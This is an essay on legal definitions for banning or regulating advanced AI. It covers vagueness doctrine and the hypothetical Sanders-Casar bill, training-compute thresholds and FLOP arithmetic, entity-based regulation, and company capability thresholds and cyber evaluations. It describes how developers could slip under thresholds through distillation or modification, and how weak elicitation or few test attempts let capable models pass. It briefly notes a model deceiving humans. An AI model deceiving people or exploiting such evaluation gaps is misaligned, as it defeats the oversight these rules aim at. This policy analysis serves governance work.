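Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found two faults in the clause that together made it unconstitutional. First, it required judges to estimate the risk in an imagined "ordinary case" of a crime, regardless of what the defendant had actually done. Nobody could say, for example, whether a person who tampers with a witness ordinarily offers a bribe or threatens violence. Second, the clause left unclear how much risk was enough. The four listed crimes gave little guidance because the kind and degree of danger they pose vary so much. The Court had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases without finding a test that lower courts could apply consistently.

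The problem of judging imagined cases would matter less under the Sanders-Casar bill, because a jury would examine the system that the defendant built. Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt that laws may apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. Many criminal laws do so, including those on reckless driving. Having a real system to examine helps the cognitive test most, since a jury could compare the system's results with those of real people. The disempowerment test is more open to the objection, because jurors would still have to imagine how a takeover would unfold and who would resist.

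The bill has the same fault about degree, because it puts no figure on "sufficient capabilities" and "could lead to" sets no minimum likelihood. Better reasoning or a longer memory could lead to superintelligence, and developers try to improve both in every new model. The six listed precursors may clarify the phrase no better than burglary and arson clarified the clause in *Johnson*, because helping to design a nuclear weapon has little in common with an AI modifying its own functions.

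Defenders of the bill would have two good replies, both drawn from *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). First, the Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation than in laws aimed at the general public, because companies can take legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means. Second, the Court held that a requirement of guilty knowledge can make a law less vague. The bill punishes only reckless violations, so a developer with no reason to suspect that a system was dangerous should escape conviction. But *Hoffman Estates* concerned a town's civil licensing rule for shops that sold drug paraphernalia, and courts are stricter about vagueness in laws that can send people to prison. The recklessness requirement also helps less if the developer can't tell which fact it refers to.

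The government could not save the ban merely by describing a future system that would obviously violate it, because *Johnson* rejected the idea that a law survives if a few cases clearly fall within it. But a court might strike down only part of the bill. In *Johnson*, the justices removed the clause about risk and left the four listed crimes in force. A court could similarly delete "could lead to" and keep the listed precursors.

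### Evasion, and the case for an agency

Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI safety, criticized bans of this general kind in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), a year before the bill appeared. She was responding to proposals to ban any AI that might lead to human extinction. She argues that if a law identifies what it prohibits only by the final outcome, nobody can apply the law until that outcome has happened, which is too late if the outcome is extinction.

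Hernández also objects that companies exploit unclear limits. Multinationals avoid tax by obeying the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, and she guesses that they get away with perhaps 80% of what they attempt. A country can survive that level of tax avoidance, but she thinks humanity might not survive if companies "80% avoided" a ban on AGI. In-house lawyers would identify the grey areas and advise developers on how to build right up to them.

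The timing objection applies only partly to the Sanders-Casar bill, which bans a capability rather than an outcome, because a model has its capabilities before anyone uses them. But conclusive proof that a model could disempower humanity might come only when that power is used, which would recreate the problem. Hernández also expected a ban to rely on fines that companies could treat as a business cost. The bill's penalties of prison and dissolution are a strong answer to that point, although heavy penalties also give companies more reason to dispute every unclear word in the law.

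One of her readers, who has dealt with Japan's tax authority, replied that unclear lines can deter evasion. The reader said Japanese officials are quick to penalise companies that break the spirit of the law, and that they publish answers to companies' questions but do not let anyone exploit loopholes in those answers. This might work for an AI regulator that grants and withdraws licences, but not for the criminal ban, because a US court can't imprison an executive for violating the spirit of a statute.

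The bill's supporters can also argue that its design would let experts revise the rules as they learnt more, whereas Congress might take years to amend a definition. Congress would state the purpose, which is to stop anyone building AI that could disempower humanity, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientific experts, would write the detailed rules. Developers would submit plans before they began work and would need final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The main alternative is to rely on developers' own promises. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Sanders's office pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps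 to keep that promise.

American drug law gives the argument a precedent. Congress lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", and people can go to prison for making the drug while the ban is in force. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Chemists get fair notice because the official order names the substance. An AI department could give developers similar notice by publishing the test results or technical features that make a system illegal.

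Delegation would cure the vagueness only if the criminal ban depended on the department's published list. If prosecutors could also charge a developer directly under the words "disempower humanity", the list would not protect anyone. The department would also need to find features it could measure, and publish them before a company built the system. Its staff would be better qualified for that work than members of Congress.

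### What arms control measures

Hernández proposes banning precursors, the measurable things that make a catastrophe possible. Her model is nuclear arms control, which sets measurable limits instead of banning "whatever weapons might end humanity". She cites zero-yield limits on nuclear tests, "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

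Her examples are less like bans than she suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections using "significant quantities", which are roughly the amounts of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. A country may lawfully own tonnes of plutonium, as Japan does, if inspectors can account for it. The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement to restrict exports. The treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions has never entered into force.

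A better example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. Sanders has cited their negotiations as a model for an agreement with China. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and both sides destroyed their stocks under inspection. The United States later accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. But that dispute was about a missile's range, which is a much narrower question than whether a weapon could end civilisation.

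Precursors of this kind suit the strict liability that Hernández wants, under which a company is responsible whether or not it meant to break the rule. She cites European product liability and US export controls as examples. US export controls impose strict liability only for civil penalties, because a criminal conviction requires proof of a wilful violation. Strict liability is fairest when a company can measure beforehand whether it would break the rule. Applying it to a phrase like "could lead to superintelligence" would make the problem of fair notice worse.

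### The bill's own precursors

The Sanders-Casar bill partly follows this approach by listing six characteristics, but it gives no quantities for them. Reason argues that the list already covers AI from today's leading companies. It cites the sponsors' own press release, which said that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list.

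The argument is strong, but the word "automate" is more open to dispute than Reason allows. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, so a developer could argue that its models do much of the work but have not automated the whole process, because people still choose the projects and judge the results. Courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The alternative, "greatly accelerate", would be harder to avoid. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. The July incident also suggests that some models would meet the criterion of deceiving humans.

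Tom's Guide is right that the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot, since older and weaker models may have none of the six characteristics. But the list could effectively ban the most capable models from the day the bill took effect. The sponsors may not mind, because they also want to pause advanced development. Voters and legislators who thought they were supporting a ban on a future technology, however, might object to losing products people already use.

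Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed slowing the same kind of research without banning it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he suggested on 30 November a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Casar replied the same night by repeating his call for a ban. A court can easily check whether a company has waited 90 days, but the law would still have to define which models were powerful enough to require the wait.

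### A limit on computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, tried to define a measurable precursor to AI that could disempower humanity in a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft sets limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit laws use to measure the computation that goes into training a model. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers could do smaller runs above 10²² FLOP only under monitoring.

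Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking the chips, much as nuclear inspectors track plutonium. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to operate in a monitored facility. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars and few factories can make one, so governments have a reasonable chance of finding large collections.

The Sanders-Casar bill uses a similar measure, but only for its temporary pause. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the head of the new department would adjust every year. MIRI's limit is a tenth as high, and training for many models already on sale exceeded it. The limit is low to leave a margin of safety, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. MIRI's researchers accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the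 American lead, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

One of Hernández's readers proposed another set of fixed limits, which shows how outdated a precise limit can become. The proposal would ban training any model with more than a trillion parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. The reader accepted that the limits might be too strict but preferred to err on the side of caution.

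Limits on computation can also become too loose. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as now, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but deciding which research advances towards superintelligence takes the same kind of judgement that makes the Sanders-Casar definition hard to apply.

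## Can training compute or company size mark the line?

The laws now in force also use training compute as a threshold, but the consequences of crossing it are much milder than under MIRI's draft. Developers in California or the EU may train models of any size, but above the threshold they take on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, and New York and Illinois have adopted California's figure. California's heavier duties also depend on the company's revenue.

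### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute. One is the number of parameters, or weights. The other is the number of tokens, the word-sized fragments of text in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

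For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is above the EU line and below the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a real model of about this size, and the research group Epoch AI puts it at 3.8 × 10²⁵. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens crosses both lines:

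6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token, but many recent models don't. A developer can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. By this method, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 94 days.

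The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments that only informed staff.

### Why legislators chose compute

A company has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the model will use. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, so the notice can be due well before training ends.

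*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists further advantages. Compute tracks capability more closely than parameter count or dataset size does, and is harder for developers to manipulate. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, also described compute as the most attractive threshold based on a model's cost, but advised legislators to combine it with other measures for most purposes.

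A model's training compute is hard to dispute only if you can see the company's records. Epoch AI listed 33 models, up to mid-2025, that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could make high-precision estimates for only nine. For many of the others, it estimated compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It thought Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that straddles the American line. A regulator using this measure needs the power to inspect training records.

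### How the EU's presumption works

In the EU, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission doesn't have to prove anything about the model first. Crossing the threshold does not settle the model's legal status, however, because the developer can rebut the presumption by proving that the model lacks these capabilities.

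A developer that wants to contest the presumption sends its arguments with the notification. These can include test results, or forecasts if training is still under way. The European Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, considering how far the model exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting them, it must let the developer respond to a draft decision. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially. These guidelines do not bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

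The Commission refuses to consider the argument that a developer's safeguards have removed the risk, because it treats safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk that the model still poses. In most cases, then, the developer has to show that its model is not very capable.

The Act judges whether a model is weak by comparing it with the most advanced models. A company that trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 would have a reasonable case for exemption, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had already used about 30 times as much by early 2025. But a model that can help somebody make a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when a better model is released. The comparison keeps the law focused on the most advanced models rather than on every model above a fixed level of danger.

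The presumption also gives no protection to models below the line, since the Commission can designate one on other grounds.

### Who can move the line, and in which direction

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, up or down, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects.

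So far, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But it had not committed to a change by April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), and the Act's consolidated text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

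California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The official who could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could not lower it. Yet the bill tells the official to set the threshold where it best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking account of more efficient algorithms. The two provisions could conflict. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today, and better methods cut that to a third every year:

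today: 3 × 10²⁶

after one year: 1 × 10²⁶

after two years: 3.3 × 10²⁵

after three years: 1.1 × 10²⁵

Within about a year, a developer could build the dangerous model without exceeding the American line. Even with good evidence that the line was too high, the official might be unable to lower it, and Congress would have to pass an amendment. The EU's lower line would still cover the model for all three years, and the Commission could then lower that line further.

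The restriction is sensible because lowering the line brings new companies under regulation, and Congress may want to keep that decision for itself. Forecasts also suggest the lines will soon cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research centre GovAI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

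As computation gets cheaper, unremarkable models can cross a fixed compute threshold, and as methods improve, highly capable models can stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt the unremarkable models, but also more of the capable ones.

Drafts of SB 1047 contained a remedy for each error. The May 2024 version also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, which would have included models that reached that performance with less compute. The final version dropped that clause and covered a new model only if its training also cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded large models that had become cheap to train. A legislature could use both provisions, but the first would require it to decide how to measure performance.

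Updating the threshold would also be slow. The FRONTIER Act requires the usual federal process, in which an agency publishes a proposal and answers public comments. This can take several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A new figure would then take effect no sooner than 180 days later. According to the same paper, a narrow power to adjust a compute threshold may also not let an agency switch to another measure if a technical breakthrough makes compute a poor guide.

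### What the count misses

Part of that breakthrough has already happened. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, but training compute doesn't include the computation they use while thinking. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this central to its case against compute thresholds. It cites o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini probably fell below even the EU's compute threshold.

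According to Caputo (2025), regulators could roughly predict what a new model would be able to do from the resources that went into it when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up initial training. Those predictions become less reliable if more of the improvement comes from other sources.

A developer can also get under the lines by distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The student acquires much of the teacher's ability. Suppose a student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which the teacher wrote 1 trillion. If the teacher has 1 trillion parameters, writing each token takes about two operations per parameter:

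training the student: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴

writing the teacher's text: 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴

total: 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Commission would count both amounts if the teacher's text was private. It would not count the compute used to train the teacher, even if that was 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the student would stay below both lines. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises the same omission in the industry's recommendations, calling it the "distillation loophole". New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the legislature removed this provision in March 2026. Counting all the compute used to train the teacher would create the opposite problem, because even a tiny student that could only sort e-mails would cross the line.

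Modified models raise a similar problem. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 400 billion parameters, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers have stripped the safeguards from openly published models with a tiny fraction of that amount.

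Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the largest models, so regulators who watch those models will have some warning before smaller ones catch up. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any line that legislators draw today. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold as an early warning, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a model can be good enough for a terrorist without being the best available.

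### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what its manufacturer does next, so American regulators approve each drug. A bank can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight through a failure in its own processes, so regulators supervise the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also run hundreds of small models, each below a compute threshold, together as one system.

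Supervising the company also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. The developer could report regularly on the abilities of every model it was training, storing or using. A model distilled from another would come under the same supervision if the same company trained both.

A company could try to evade the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to notice. The California Report also warned that general measures of a company, such as its number of employees, are a poor guide to the AI it builds. A test based on AI spending largely addresses that concern.

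The sample clause still has a definition problem, because it counts only research aimed at models with abilities such as reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase close to the disputed wording of the Sanders-Casar cognitive test. But the wording matters less here, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI could hardly claim to be aiming lower.

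The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They suggest that society would have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but argue that the largest developers would still need special supervision.

### Revenue and spending tiers

American legislators have mostly combined the two approaches. A company must first train, or begin to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its size then determines how much more it has to do. The financial tests are:

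| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, large developer | over $500 million | no test | previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | previous 36 months |

Both measures count a company's affiliates, which makes them harder to avoid by splitting the business. Mayer Brown (2025) confirms this for California. In California, a developer that crosses only the compute line has lighter reporting duties and does not need a risk framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would need an independent audit every year, and very large ones would also face assessment by a licensed private body.

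Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could spend $6 billion of its investors' money over three years, earn $40 million, and train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would fall outside California's upper tier, and outside both federal tiers because they require revenue as well as spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it if it spent about $2 billion a year. A revenue test protects companies that can't afford the paperwork, but this one could afford it. The federal bill comes closer to covering such a start-up than the draft that preceded it, the Great American AI Act, which set its upper tier at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

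### What crossing the line establishes

The Biden administration chose 10²⁶ FLOP as its threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that level. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that the most capable models in 2024 had used no more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model above the threshold would have used more than twice as much compute, and no one knew what it would be able to do.

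American chemicals law also uses novelty as a trigger. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of the substances that companies have made in the United States, and before a manufacturer makes anything that isn't on it, the agency must examine the substance for harm and clear it. The agency adds to the list as chemicals become familiar, whereas the 10²⁶ compute threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. Grok-3 passed that threshold in February 2025, so a model that barely exceeds it at the end of 2026 is no longer novel.

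A threshold based on training compute or company size works like the income above which people must file a tax return. Authorities use it to decide whom to examine, and being above it doesn't imply wrongdoing. Mistakes are tolerable when the main consequence is paperwork. They would matter far more if crossing the threshold triggered a ban, because the ban would outlaw some harmless models and permit some dangerous ones.

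Suppose two developers each train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One removes detailed information about pathogens from the training data and guards the weights closely, while the other leaves the information in and publishes the weights. Because both models used the same amount of compute, a regulator would have to find out what each could do and who could use it to judge which was more dangerous.

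## Can a capability test mark the line?

A regulator would need capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to tell apart two models trained with the same amount of compute. The leading developers already run such tests and have published policies that link the results to safeguards through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. A capability threshold is a closer proxy for danger than training compute because it concerns what a model could do or help someone do. To give it legal force, though, a legislature would need definitions precise enough to apply and tests reliable enough to stand up in court.

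### From a feared scenario to a duty

Anthropic describes its original safety policy as a set of "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. Writing such a commitment takes five steps, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) works through for cyberattacks.

They begin with a scenario in which criminals use a model to take over a company's network. The model would need to carry out a long chain of actions without human help, such as getting in and moving from one machine to the next. They test this ability on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. A model passes if it does so using no more than 100 million tokens, and its developer would then have to add stronger safeguards.

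A model can also become more capable between tests, as its developer trains it further or gives it better tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore adds "alert thresholds", which indicate that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment.

Few real thresholds are as complete as the one Anterola and colleagues propose. None of the three leading companies' policies names a test or a pass mark for biology or cyberattacks. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

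### Where the companies draw their lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise this policy, but it still used the policy's definitions to rate a new model in September. The main thresholds in the three policies are:

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower line | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Helps people with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons |
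| Biology, higher line | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | None | Replaces the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon |
| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
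| AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates research | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or can do the work of any research team at similar cost | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result. Google DeepMind therefore also has to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they would cause. A model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

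The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For its lower biology threshold, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and the baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons seems to be a world with only the best models of 2023. With an earlier baseline, more of a model's help counts towards the threshold.

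Such differences affected how two models were classified in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step takeover in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated it High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and, according to Anterola and colleagues, met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's own policy had no cyber threshold.

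Anthropic does address the danger in other ways. Its separate compliance document for California sets out capability tiers for cyberattacks, and the company limits direct access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted users. But a regulator who relied only on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would have found a duty for the weaker model but not for the stronger one.

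The thresholds for AI research could divide the companies in the same way. Anthropic's requires a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation. One test for OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A model that tripled the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

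METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled makes this problem more than hypothetical. But that estimate covered only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. The threshold also compares the current pace with the fastest pace Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Careful people could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

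Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a line. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind can release a model above a threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker protection. Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans for itself and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow the stricter ones if other companies don't. A careless release by one company could therefore make it easier for others to justify their own.

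### How the law reaches company thresholds

California's SB 53 turns some of these private choices into legal duties, because it requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks that include their thresholds. But the documents that companies have written for this purpose are separate from their best-known policies. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and Anthropic likewise has its Frontier Compliance Framework.

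Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats", and leaves the statutory definitions to the company's compliance documents. The policy is voluntary, while the document that California can enforce concerns the smaller harms in SB 53.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to consider smaller disasters than its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* does, but the company kept almost the same capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biology. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes SB 53's much lower figures. Yet its upper two tiers in those two areas are almost word for word the High and Critical levels in the *Preparedness Framework*.

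The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding about the form of a threshold. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also do this for loss of control, for which SB 53 does not require a separate tier. But each developer still chooses the acceptable tier and its own safety margin. The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have no consensus on what the phrase means.

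A promise has to be specific before anyone can prove that a company broke it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The companies have revised their policies since then, and the scores measure what they promised, not how carefully they behaved. Even so, Stelling and colleagues have good reason to say that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

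OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how hard a violation could be to prove. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, and was holding back its largest planned run. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

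On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. A critic could argue that it had broken its promise to halt development, because work continued in August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that it had specified the necessary controls before each piece of work resumed. A court would have little independent basis for finding OpenAI at fault, because the company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and set the standard that allowed it to continue.

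The threshold still had an effect, because OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs that no statute required. But a company can change its threshold. SB 53 lets a developer make material changes to its framework without permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between February and July 2026, and it could revise a legally required framework just as often.

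### What the cyber tests establish

There is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts set the model to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, and that the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. One of these ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a web page.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) in December. It reported that both models took over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute considers this result to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both. A court could give such a result considerable weight because the tester did not build the model and has no product to sell.

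OpenAI's lawyers could still point out that the network had no active defenders, that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The point about safeguards is weak, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without them. The missing defenders matter more, because a real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off. The result therefore does not show how often an attack would succeed in practice.

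Success on a test is much better evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a network unaided has shown that it has the ability, but if a model fails, the testers may not have got the best out of it. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes giving the model suitable tools, good instructions and enough computation. On the 32-step network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails within the token budget of a legal test might therefore succeed for a criminal who uses ten times as many tokens.

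OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-off test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it also treats some tests as able to show that a model has not reached a threshold. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a low score rules out an ability only if the testers elicited something close to the model's best performance.

Small numbers of attempts cause a further problem. Suppose a model can complete the takeover 20% of the time. The chance that it fails ten attempts in a row is

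0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so about one in nine such models would escape a rule that required one success in ten. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to about one in 800.

Anterola and colleagues try to prevent a single lucky run from putting a model over the line. They propose that a model should cross it only when the lower end of the statistical range for its success rate is above zero. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the range is roughly 3% to 56%. But with the method they choose, even 1 success in 10 gives a lower end of about 0.25%, and any success at all puts it above zero, so one lucky run is still enough. A legislature could fix this by requiring the lower end to exceed a higher figure, such as 5%, though it would then have to justify that figure.

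### When everyone passes

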